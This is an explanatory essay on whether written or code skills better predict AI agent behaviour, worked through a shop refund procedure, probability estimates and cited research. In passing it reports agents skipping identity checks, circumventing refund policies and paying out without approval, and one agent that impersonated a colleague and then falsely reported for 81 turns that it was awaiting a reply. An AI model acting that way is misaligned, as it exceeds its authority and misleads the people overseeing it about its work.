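# Code Skills and Written Skills as Predictors of What an AI Agent Does

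## What agent skills are and the two ways to store them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse for a class of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms or refunding orders. Developers store skills in two main ways. A written skill is a set of natural-language instructions that the model reads and carries out itself. A code skill is a program that the agent calls and an interpreter (software that executes programs) runs. The same procedure can be stored either way, but a reader may learn much more about what the agent will do from one version than from the other.

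A language model alone only turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, count it as an agent only when surrounding software gives it at least tools to act with and a memory that carries over between calls. This software, called the harness, gives the model its context (the text the model has in view at a given moment), offers it actions and carries out the ones it picks. In Anthropic's terms, the coding tool Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and changing an environment; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

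A written procedure in the model's context can shape behavior but enforces nothing, as Gertler and colleagues note. A check that must happen needs a control outside the model's discretion. For example, a model may not follow an instruction to get approval for large refunds, but a payment system can reject any large refund without an approval number. Harnesses also differ enough that a prediction about a model is of little use unless it specifies the harness. On 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, although that comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

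A model learns many procedures in training, but its weights, the numbers that training sets, are a poor place for some of them. This is one reason to store procedures separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge in weights as static, opaque and often weak in specialized or fast-changing domains. For example, the model has probably never seen a particular shop's refund limit, and the shop may change it next month.

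The other part applies even when the model can already do the job. It still has to rebuild the workflow on every run, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that the rebuilt versions vary: steps go missing, tool use is unstable, and the agent stops at different points. They attribute many errors to this instability rather than to an inability to perform any single action. With a stored procedure, the model selects and follows a workflow instead of inventing one. The procedure can include the steps, rules of thumb for choosing between branches, and limits on what counts as an acceptable way to finish.

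Stored procedures seem to help agents if someone has prepared them carefully. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), cite results from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks with automatic checkers. Curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. These figures measure success, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted what the agents would do.

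### One refund procedure, stored twice

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. The procedure has eight steps: find the order, confirm the customer's identity, check the 30-day window, check the amount against a limit, get approval if it is above the limit, issue the refund, log it, and notify the customer. As a written skill, it could be a file called SKILL.md:

```markdown
---
name: refund-order
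description: Refunds a customer's order under the 30-day
  policy. Use when a customer asks for money back.
---
1. Find the order.
2. Confirm that the person asking is the customer who
   placed it. If you cannot, decline and stop.
3. Check that the purchase is no more than 30 days old.
   If it is older, decline and stop.
4. Check whether the refund is above the limit of
   200 dollars.
5. If it is, get a supervisor's approval. If the
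   supervisor refuses, decline and stop.
6. Issue the refund.
7. Record the refund and the reason in the log.
8. Notify the customer.
```

As a code skill, it could be a function in Python:

```python
LIMIT = 200

def refund_order(order_id, amount, reason):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if not confirm_identity(order.customer):
        return "declined: identity not confirmed"
    if days_since(order.purchase_date) > 30:
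        return "declined: outside the 30-day window"
    if amount > LIMIT:
        if not get_approval(order, amount, reason):
            return "declined: approval refused"
    issue_refund(order, amount)
    write_log(order, amount, reason)
    notify_customer(order, amount)
    return "refunded"
```

The names inside the function, such as `find_order` and `confirm_identity`, stand for ordinary software that the shop already runs. To use the skill the agent supplies three arguments, the values in brackets after the function's name, and gets back a short string of text. Everything in between is the interpreter's work. (The idea is not new: the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager saved JavaScript functions as skills, and in CodeAct agents write their actions as Python.)

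Researchers have also seen agents mishandle refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. They looked for unauthorized changes, skipped identity checks, circumvented policies and wrong amounts. The most recent models broke the rules far less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

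### The Agent Skills format

The SKILL.md file above follows a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Skills*, the announcement, described skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that Claude loads when needed. An engineering post of 16 October, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, explained the design. Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI had already adopted skills by then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*.

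Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file begins with frontmatter, a block of labelled values, two of which are required. The `name` must match the folder's name and have at most 64 characters, all lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. The `description` has at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors may add a license, a compatibility note, their own metadata, and an experimental list of tools the agent is pre-approved to run.

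The body follows the frontmatter and contains the instructions. It has no required structure, but step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases are recommended. The folder may also contain `scripts/` for executable code, `references/` for further documentation and `assets/` for templates and data. A skill with both written instructions and scripts is a mixed package.

An agent may have hundreds of skills installed, far more text than it could usefully keep in its context, so it loads them in stages. When a session starts, the harness adds the name and description of every skill to the context, using about 100 tokens for each (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md file, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. Files in the subfolders come last, and only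 if the agent opens or runs them.

Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF documents. Claude runs a command to read the skill's SKILL.md, finds a reference to a second file about forms, and chooses to open that as well. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

Staged loading matters for predicting the agent. When the model decides whether to use the refund skill, it has seen the skill's description but none of its eight steps, so rewording step 5 cannot affect that decision. A person may even know more about a bundled script than the agent does, because the person can read the whole file, while the agent may know little more than the script's name and any description of it in SKILL.md.

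The format is also loose. In *Agent Skills*, the developer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". It doesn't require an agent to follow the steps in the body in order, or at all. Even the list of tools only permits the agent to use them, without requiring it to.

### The four parts of a skill

Jiang and colleagues offer a definition of a skill that covers both formats. They write a skill as a tuple,

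$$S = (C, \pi, T, R),$$

where each letter stands for something a reusable procedure needs. To state them they use the observations $O$ that the agent can receive, its possible goals $G$, its possible actions $A$, the history $H$ of what it has seen and done so far, and the library $\Sigma$ of all its skills.

The applicability condition $C: O \times G \to \{0,1\}$ takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi: O \times H \to A \cup \Sigma$ takes the observation and history and returns the next move, either an action or a call to another skill. The termination condition $T: O \times H \times G \to \{0,1\}$ indicates whether the skill has finished, successfully or not. The callable interface $R$ consists of a name, a list of parameters and a description of the return value.

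Jiang and colleagues justify each part of the list by explaining what goes wrong without it. Without $C$, the agent cannot tell when to use the skill. Without $T$, the caller does not know when to resume. Without $R$, other software cannot invoke the skill, and without $\pi$, the skill is only a label. Most of this comes from the older "options" framework in reinforcement learning, in which a reusable piece of behavior has a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping condition. The interface, $R$, is new, because a language-model agent has to call its skills explicitly.

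The definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories of past events. A tool, such as a web search, is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. A plan lasts for only one session, and a memory of past events records what happened rather than how to act. `refund_order` is a skill, even if the harness lists it in the same menu as web search, because it has several steps, conditions between them and a definite end.

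The two refund skills make different parts of the tuple explicit:

| Part | Written skill (SKILL.md) | Code skill (`refund_order`) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition $C$ | In the description, as prose for the model to judge | Not in the code; needs a separate description |
| Policy $\pi$ | Steps in prose; the model picks each action | Every step and branch, down to calls to the shop's software |
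| Termination condition $T$ | "Stop" in three of the steps, and the end of the list | A return statement at the end of every completed path |
| Interface $R$ | A name | A name, three parameters and a returned text |

The written skill does better on $C$, the applicability condition. The function contains conditions, such as the 30-day check, but they take effect only after the agent has called it. The model also needs to be told when to call the function, and developers normally do this in plain language. So in both formats, the model decides whether to use the skill by reading prose. That prose is often poor. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 138,133 public SKILL.md files, 98.1% had a description but 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use the skill. In the files without that guidance, the applicability condition is largely missing,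 and the model has to guess it from what the skill does.

If anything, the table overstates how well the written skill fits $\pi$. Under the definition, a policy gives a particular next action for each situation, but a Markdown file produces no action until a model reads it, so the policy is the file together with the model. If a different model reads the same eight lines, the shop strictly speaking has a different policy, although nobody has edited the file. A change to the software that the function calls can break it, but swapping the model doesn't change its steps. In practice, according to Jiang and colleagues, written skills are easy to write and audit but open to interpretation, and developers can't test them with traditional software testing as they can code skills.

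The interface is the least specified part of a written skill, because the frontmatter has no field for parameters or a result. A reader of SKILL.md can work out that a refund needs an order and an amount, but the agent never has to commit to those values at a single point.

### Predictability and success

A skill's predictability is how reliably someone who reads it can say in advance what the agent will do. It doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds. If the check on the purchase date in the function above used `<` instead of `>`, the function would turn away every customer who bought less than 30 days ago and let the late ones through to the next check. The skill would be useless, but it would be as predictable as before, because any programmer who read the file could foresee this before an agent ever called the function.

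Other writers make the same distinction. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to what a system will do, and distinguishes it from reliability because failure can also be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can predict fairly well how the trip will go. Two others have the same average, but their failures follow no simple pattern.

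That paper is mostly about predicting outcomes, such as whether the car arrives safely. It treats predicting every step as impractical and sometimes undesirable, since people often want an AI system to produce what they could not have produced themselves. This seems right for a creative task. A refund is different because the shop has fixed the steps in advance and cares about them for their own sake. If the agent pays out 500 dollars without approval, the shop has a problem even if the customer was entitled to the money.

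It is tempting to measure predictability by running the agent several times and seeing whether it does the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues have a metric of this kind, which they call outcome consistency. For $N$ tasks it is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, because $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$. Take the function with the wrong sign and test it on customers who deserve a refund: it gets full marks. A written skill that leads to the correct refund in four runs out of five gets only $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and the shop would obviously prefer to have that one.

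The metric also measures only whether a run succeeded, and two successful runs can take different routes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compared the agents' actions over five runs of each task. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order, even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. In the refund procedure, for example, an agent could take the same two actions in two runs but pay before getting approval in one of them.

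Consistency differs from predictability, which here means how accurately a reader can forecast the agent's behavior from the skill's text or code alone. An agent might do the same thing every time for reasons that nobody could find in the skill, and a reader would then have to watch it run before being able to predict it. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.) Once the sign error in `refund_order` is fixed, a reader can predict very well what will happen after the agent calls the function. But if a customer complains about a broken kettle without mentioning a refund, the reader can't tell from the code whether the agent will call it.

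## Which decisions each format leaves to the model

The code for `refund_order` leaves the model to decide whether to call the function about a broken kettle, which order number and amount to give it, and how to interpret the text it returns. With SKILL.md, the model also decides almost everything that happens between choosing those inputs and interpreting the result.

| Decision | Written skill | Code skill |
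|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the skill | Model | Model |
| Which order, and how much to refund | Model, at any step that needs them | Model, once, in the call |
| Whether the purchase is too old or the amount above the limit | Model | Program |
| Which step comes next, and when to stop | Model | Program |
| What the result means for the customer's request | Model | Model |

A reader who forecasts that the agent will do what the skill describes is right only if all of these decisions go as expected. For a written skill with $n$ steps, the chance of that is

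$$P(\text{invoke}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step}_i \mid \text{invoke}, \text{step}_1, \ldots, \text{step}_{i-1}).$$

The bar means "given", so the factor for step 2 is the chance that the model follows step 2 given that it used the skill and followed step 1. Following a step includes skipping it when it doesn't apply, so for a 50-dollar refund the agent follows step 5 by not contacting the supervisor.

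For a code skill, the chance is

$$P(\text{invoke}) \times P(\text{arguments}) \times P(\text{program}) \times P(\text{reading}),$$

where each factor again assumes that the earlier ones went well. The agent has to call the skill with the right arguments, the program has to behave in the present environment as it did in testing, and the model has to read the result correctly. There are four factors however many steps the program has, although a longer program has more places to break.

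### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the agent uses the skill for 90% of the requests that call for it, in either format. Suppose also that with the written skill it follows each of the eight steps 97% of the time, and that with the code skill it supplies correct arguments 95% of the time, the program behaves as tested 98% of the time, and the model reads the result correctly 97% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Real invocation rates and adherence (the share of a skill's applicable requirements that a run satisfies) vary with the model and the skill.

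$$\text{Written: } 0.9 \times 0.97^8 \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{Code: } 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 0.81$$

The code skill is ahead, but modest changes would reverse the order. The two formats would tie if the model followed each written step 98.7% of the time. With three steps instead of eight, the written skill would be ahead even if the model followed each one only 97% of the time.

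Suppose the shop moves its orders to a new system where `find_order` can find only some of them, so the program works 60% of the time. The code skill's success rate falls to $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.97 \approx 0.50$, although nobody has edited it. The first line of the written skill is just "Find the order", and a model may work out how to search the new system. If the change affects only that step, the written skill still succeeds more often than the code skill as long as the model completes the step more than about 68% of the time.

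Models sometimes adapt like this. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, removed a software library that the skills for two tasks required. Two Qwen models' success rates fell to between 33% and 67%, and the models wrote two to four times as much text on workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded on every run, but it wrote 56–69% more text because it had to diagnose the problem and install the library itself.

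So a strong model can finish a task even when the skill's assumptions no longer hold, but it does this by taking steps that aren't in the file. Someone who had read the skill might have guessed that Opus would finish the job without expecting it to install new software.

### Handing control to a program and back

Most of the four-part definition of a skill is based on the options framework from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The framework also describes how a decision-maker hands control to a stored routine. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the initiation set (the states where the option can start), $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta$ is the probability of stopping in each state. In one of the paper's examples, opening a door, the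 option can start only where there is a door, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option ends when the door is open.

A separate policy chooses among the options. It picks one, the option determines every action until it terminates, and only then does the higher policy choose again. With a code skill, the language model is the higher policy and `refund_order` is the option. (It isn't just a fixed list of actions, which Sutton and colleagues would call a macro-operator, because it responds to what it finds along the way.)

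An option can be easier to predict than the actions inside it. In another of their examples, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms, and each move goes astray a third of the time. The agent has options for walking to a room's doorways, and a model of each that predicts where it will end. Nobody can predict the individual moves, but an option that starts inside a room can end only at one of that room's two doorways, so the agent can plan room by room instead of cell by cell. Similarly, `refund_order` can complete in only four ways, one for each text it returns.

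With a written skill, the model itself chooses every primitive action (a basic action the environment offers, such as one click or one call to the shop's software), using the file as guidance.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) applied the options framework to language-model agents that play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as `explore` and `fight_melee`. The model picks a skill, and the code makes the moves. The initiation set allows any skill to start at any moment, so the model alone judges whether a skill suits the situation. Across 14 models, agents that used only skills needed about a fifth as many model calls per game as agents that used only primitive actions, so an observer would have roughly a fifth as many choices to guess.

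After every move in a skill, the software checks for trouble, such as lost health or a new monster within reach. If it finds any, it stops the skill and returns control to the model, which makes the agent less likely to keep walking into danger. A reader of the code can tell when the skill will be interrupted, but not what the model will do next.

The same is true when the library has a gap. In one game, a guard in a vault demanded that the agent drop its gold, and no skill could do that. After several useless calls, the agent dropped the gold with a primitive action, which this setup also allowed, then walked out and went back to `explore`. A careful reader of all 78 skills could have spotted the gap but not predicted how the agent would fill it. A shop can avoid this kind of surprise by giving its agent no way to issue refunds except the refund function, but then if the function fails,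 the customer gets nothing until a person steps in.

### A missed step and a wrong order number

The two formats fail in different ways, even where they fail equally often. A mistake in reading the written skill may affect only one part of the procedure. Suppose the model misreads step 3 and counts the 30 days from delivery instead of purchase. The agent may accept a late request, but it can still confirm the customer's identity, ask for approval, and log the refund correctly.

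With the code skill, suppose the customer has bought both a kettle and a toaster, and the agent passes the toaster's order number. The program finds the toaster order, confirms that this customer placed it, checks its date, issues the refund, logs it and sends the notification. It refunds the wrong order flawlessly. None of its checks can catch the mistake, because they all concern the toaster. The model's reading of the result is no help either, since the function returns the word "refunded" whichever order it was. (Returning the name of the item would at least give the model a chance to notice.)

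An agent working from prose could also pick the toaster order, but the details of that order may come up again at each step, so it has more chances to notice that something is wrong. It may not use them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

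Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that having more chances to notice an error helps less than one might expect. It doesn't show how often agents recover in general, because a run in which an agent noticed and fixed its error would probably not be among the failures.

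### What the multiplication leaves out

Both formulas are the chain rule of probability, so they are exact if every factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Measuring each step separately and multiplying the rates is much easier, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent follows each of the eight steps in 97% of runs. If all the misses fall in the same 3% of runs, the agent completes the whole procedure correctly 97% of the time. If no two misses fall in the same run, it does so only 76% of the time. Treating the steps as independent gives 78%, which is close to the worst case. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the general point that each step builds on the agent's own earlier output, so errors are correlated, and accurate confidence at every step is little help in judging the whole run.

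*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption on chains of up to 20 tasks that agents carry out through web interfaces for software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks on average, which predicts that it would pass $0.949^{20} \approx 35\%$ of 20-task chains. It passed 72.7%. Across 19 models, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%, excluding the worlds where no model could pass some of the chains.

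Part of the gap may come from the grading, because Wan and colleagues checked the final task and the earlier results it depended on, but not every intermediate one. They also suggest that failures cluster, because a model that handles the early tasks in a setting tends to handle the later ones. Whatever the cause, the gap is a reason not to treat $0.97^8$ as a forecast for a real agent.

Dependence on earlier output can also reduce an agent's accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) introduced the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Performance improved when the model could see only its most recent turns. Larger models are still prone to the effect, but reasoning at length before answering removes it, according to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). In long runs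 that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examines, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

These findings have limited bearing on the written-skill formula. Each factor is the chance that the agent follows a step given that it has followed every earlier one, so what happens after the first miss cannot lower the chance of a perfect run. It does affect how far imperfect runs depart from the written steps, and it distorts the measurements, because a step's average success rate includes runs that had already gone wrong.

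Recovery is missing from the formulas too. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) offers a simple way to add it. If a step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent then checks it, the new probability is

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the check catches a real error and $r$ the chance that the agent then repairs it, while $f$ is the chance of a false alarm on a correct step and $b$ the chance that the agent then breaks that step. With $p = 0.97$, $c = 0.5$, $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.02$ and $b = 0.5$, all invented for illustration, eight steps all go right 80% of the time with the check and 78% without it. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, the figure with the check drops to 71%. The agent would then do better not to check, because most steps are already correct and the check creates more chances to break a step than to repair one.

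A repaired run may still differ from what the reader expected. If the agent pays out 500 dollars, notices that it has no approval and then gets approval, the shop's records may end up correct, but anyone who predicted approval before payment was wrong.

Other departures from a skill do no harm. An agent that notifies the customer before writing the log has reversed steps 7 and 8, but the shop probably won't care. In APIFlow-Bench, the median successful run on the 20-task chains used 14 calls, because agents could often reach the goal without performing every task. Those agents broke no rule, since their instructions gave a goal rather than a list of steps. A strict count of followed steps counts a harmless swap the same as a serious one, and a forecast of the things the shop cares about could be right more than 71% of the time.

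Finally, some steps require judgment. Suppose the shop added a step to refuse refunds when the customer had obviously misused the product. A reader could be nearly certain that the agent would consider whether there was misuse, and still have no idea what it would decide about a particular kettle. Turning the skill into code doesn't help much, because the function would have to call a model to decide or take the decision as an argument.

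In *RunAgent* (2026), which carries out plans written in natural language, a model decides whether each step runs as Python or goes to a language model. Python is preferred for algorithmic steps, and the language model for creative or linguistic ones. Because a model makes this choice, a reader can't be sure which steps will run as code, except where the plan's author has marked a step with a prefix that sets the method.

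### The model as an interpreter of prose

One could object that the contrast between code skills and written skills is artificial, because a written skill is also a program, written in English instead of Python, with the model as its interpreter. Chen and colleagues take this view, writing that "skills are code, and LLMs are processors". This seems right as a description, since both kinds of skill need something else to carry them out.

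Prediction depends on how much a reader can know about the interpreter. Python's public rules determine what `amount > LIMIT` does, regardless of what its author intended. No comparable rules exist for what a given model will do with an English sentence. The harness also affects the result. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the same scheduling skill in two harnesses. It scored 100 in a minimal harness and 0 in OpenCode, where the longer context led to a formatting error that made the output unreadable. A model may also ignore a skill it has loaded, whereas Python's rules determine which lines of a program run.

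Long procedures are a problem for models in a way that they aren't for ordinary interpreters. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models explicit arithmetic procedures to carry out without running code. The average accuracy of the first answer was 63% for procedures of 5 steps and 20% for those of 95. Some models answered too early or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure had. These were open-weight models, many of them small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents.

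Changing the rules tests the objection more directly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs and formal rules for executing them. With the usual rules, the best accuracy in predicting a program's final state was about 90%. They then swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, for example making a plus sign mean subtraction. Under such changes, and with more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the task was to write out every step of the execution, the best models reached only 35%. An ordinary interpreter built for the new rules would not make these errors. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

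If the same habit carries over to prose, a model interprets ordinary instructions more reliably than unusual ones. Suppose the shop's file defines "refund" as store credit. The agent might follow that definition, or it might revert to the usual meaning and return the money. When the refund policy is conventional, this tendency is harmless and may even help the reader, who is likely to fill in the gaps the same way the model does.

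The objection also gets stronger as models improve. If an agent followed each step 99.9% of the time, it would complete all eight correctly in more than 99% of the runs in which it used the skill, and the shop could treat the file as a program for most purposes. But the reader would still have to know which model and harness would run it, and SKILL.md doesn't have to name either.

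## How models carry out a written procedure

Suppose a customer wants to return a coffee machine bought 12 days ago for 190 dollars, plus 15 dollars for delivery. The agent loads the refund skill, which adds its eight steps to the model's context alongside the customer's message, the harness's instructions and the list of available tools. On every turn, the model produces its next action from all of this text, without an interpreter to execute the steps. It has to work out what each step means, whether it applies, which tool call would carry it out, how far the run has progressed and whether the run has finished.

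Step 2 is to confirm that the person asking placed the order, but it leaves the method open. The model might request the email address on the order, or it might accept the customer's login as confirmation. Step 4 sets a 200-dollar limit but leaves open whether the refund includes delivery, which would take it from under the limit to over it. An agent that leaves out the delivery charge will skip step 5, which is consistent with a reasonable reading of the file.

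Unlike a Python interpreter, which tracks the line it has reached, a model has no separate record of its place in a procedure unless it writes itself a checklist. It otherwise infers its place from the record of its earlier actions. It also has to carry information forward, which it can do poorly. In the arithmetic procedures that Panda and colleagues tested, average accuracy fell by a further 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier rather than only the most recent result. The models almost never replaced a wrong first answer with a right one.

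*SkillJuror* (2026) found that agents also tend to consult a skill early and then work without returning to it. When the researchers reorganized skills so that agents could open supporting files as needed, the share of runs with skill use at scattered points rose from 20.7% to 48.4%. Agents went back to the files while checking and repairing their work. An agent processing a refund, for example, might open the approval rules at step 5 instead of relying on text it read many turns earlier.

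In most harnesses, a run ends when the model writes a reply without requesting another action. The model can do that before step 1, after step 6 or after step 8, where the list ends, but it can also continue past step 8.

### Departures from the steps

An agent with the whole file in its context can still depart from it. It might skip a step, for example by refunding the coffee machine and notifying the customer but never writing the log entry. The shop would then find out only when somebody checks the accounts. Doing the steps out of order can also cause harm, even if the agent completes all of them. If it notifies the customer before issuing the refund, and the payment then fails, the customer has been told about a refund that never arrived.

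In a substitution, the agent replaces a step with a different action. For example, when the payment tool returns an error, the agent might give store credit of the same value. An agent stops early if, for example, it asks the supervisor for approval, tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and ends the run before the supervisor has answered.

With mechanical application, the agent does exactly what the text requires in a situation the text doesn't fit. Suppose the shop charged a customer twice for one order, and the customer notices after 45 days. The shop meant the 30-day window for people who change their minds, but step 3 contains no exception, so the agent declines the refund and stops. The shop's owner would call this a mistake, but someone who had read the file would probably have predicted it.

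Researchers who grade agents against a skill make these distinctions differently. In *SkillCoach* (2026), a judge model marks each key step as completed, partial, missing, wrong or not needed, and must cite a specific event in the trajectory as evidence. It would mark the skipped log entry as missing and the store credit probably as wrong, but it has no separate mark for two swapped steps. *SIGIL* (2026) defines adherence to include order and branch conditions. Neither method would clearly count the refusal after 45 days as an error, since the agent did what step 3 required.

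Repetition in a skill's text may be one reason models apply it mechanically. Yang, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026), using 165 decision points from a simulation of household tasks. At each point one action was correct, and another, such as opening the microwave, was relevant to the task but didn't fit the current state. The researchers varied how many times the skill contained the word "microwave", from zero to eight, without changing the skill's length. The more often the word appeared, the more strongly Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, favored the unsuitable action.

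Replacing the repeated word with another removed much of the effect, while replacing an equally frequent but unrelated word did little. In a further test, repetition also changed which actions models went on to choose. (Oddly, the bias was much weaker when the model received the same skill as an image.)

If larger models have the same bias, they will be harder to predict. The refund skill contains the words "decline and stop" three times, once for each check that can fail. A human reader would not take that repetition as a reason to decline more often.

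### Skills that agents misapplied or ignored

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) compared agents' behavior on command-line and software tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no stored experience. In the second, it had workflow memory, which consists of cleaned-up records of earlier runs. In the third, it had a skill, a SKILL.md file that a model had distilled from those same runs, so the skill and the workflow memory differed mainly in form.

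To classify how runs succeeded or failed, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe 240 sampled runs in free text. They kept 238 of the resulting labels and used a model to merge them into 12 modes. A human annotator checked the labels against the runs and independently sorted them into the modes, agreeing with the model on 95.8% of the labels.

A model judge then compared 528 sets of three runs, one from each arm on the same task, and assigned each run a single mode. Each prompt contained shortened versions of all three runs, the task, the modes and the skill. The table gives the main failure modes and the success rates, which come from the benchmarks' own tests.

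| Outcome | No stored experience | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the task | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Skill guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Environment or setup failure | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Faulty algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Checked the work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

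The 10.0% comes to about 53 runs, roughly a quarter of the number that failed in the skill arm. The skill often contained plausible guidance, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed a condition or relied on an assumption that no longer held. The label also covers agents that ignored the skill, and the paper doesn't give separate figures. The 10.0% is not the share of runs that departed from the text, because an agent that skipped two steps and still passed the tests would most likely count as a success.

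The same label appears on 0.8% of the runs with no stored experience (about four runs) and 0.4% of those with workflow memory (about two). Those agents had no skill, so they can't have misapplied or ignored one. The judge could see the skill, so it may have marked a run for going against guidance the agent had never received. In the runs with workflow memory, it may have applied the label to a misused memory. It may also have confused the runs.

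Confusion is quite plausible, because the judge labeled 10.4% of the runs with no stored experience as "skill-guided success", even though those runs had no skill to guide them. That error is as large as the 10.0% in the skill arm. The 10.0% could still be about right, since skill-guided success was at least possible in that arm. But people checked the list of modes and not the 528 comparisons, so the figure is a rough estimate from one judge.

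Agents did 6 percentage points better with the skills than with workflow memory. The 3-point gain over no stored experience could be due to chance. According to the judge, the skill worked by supplying a usable procedure in 65.7% of cases and missing facts in only 4.5%.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a shop's checkout without skipping its calls to outside services. With no stored experience, the agent's version responded in 7 milliseconds but failed the test because it bypassed those services. With workflow memory, the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. The skill advised starting a dependent request as soon as its data arrived. The agent did this, and the checkout took about 710 milliseconds. Someone who had read the skill could have predicted this decisive change to the code.

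### Tests that supply the procedure

When an agent fails at a real task, it is often hard to tell whether it misunderstood the procedure or understood it but made a mistake carrying it out. Two experiments from 2025 addressed this by giving models the whole procedure and testing how well they executed it.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same number of disks.

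The position of a model's first error was also hard to predict. Without the algorithm, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 in the twelve-disk puzzle.

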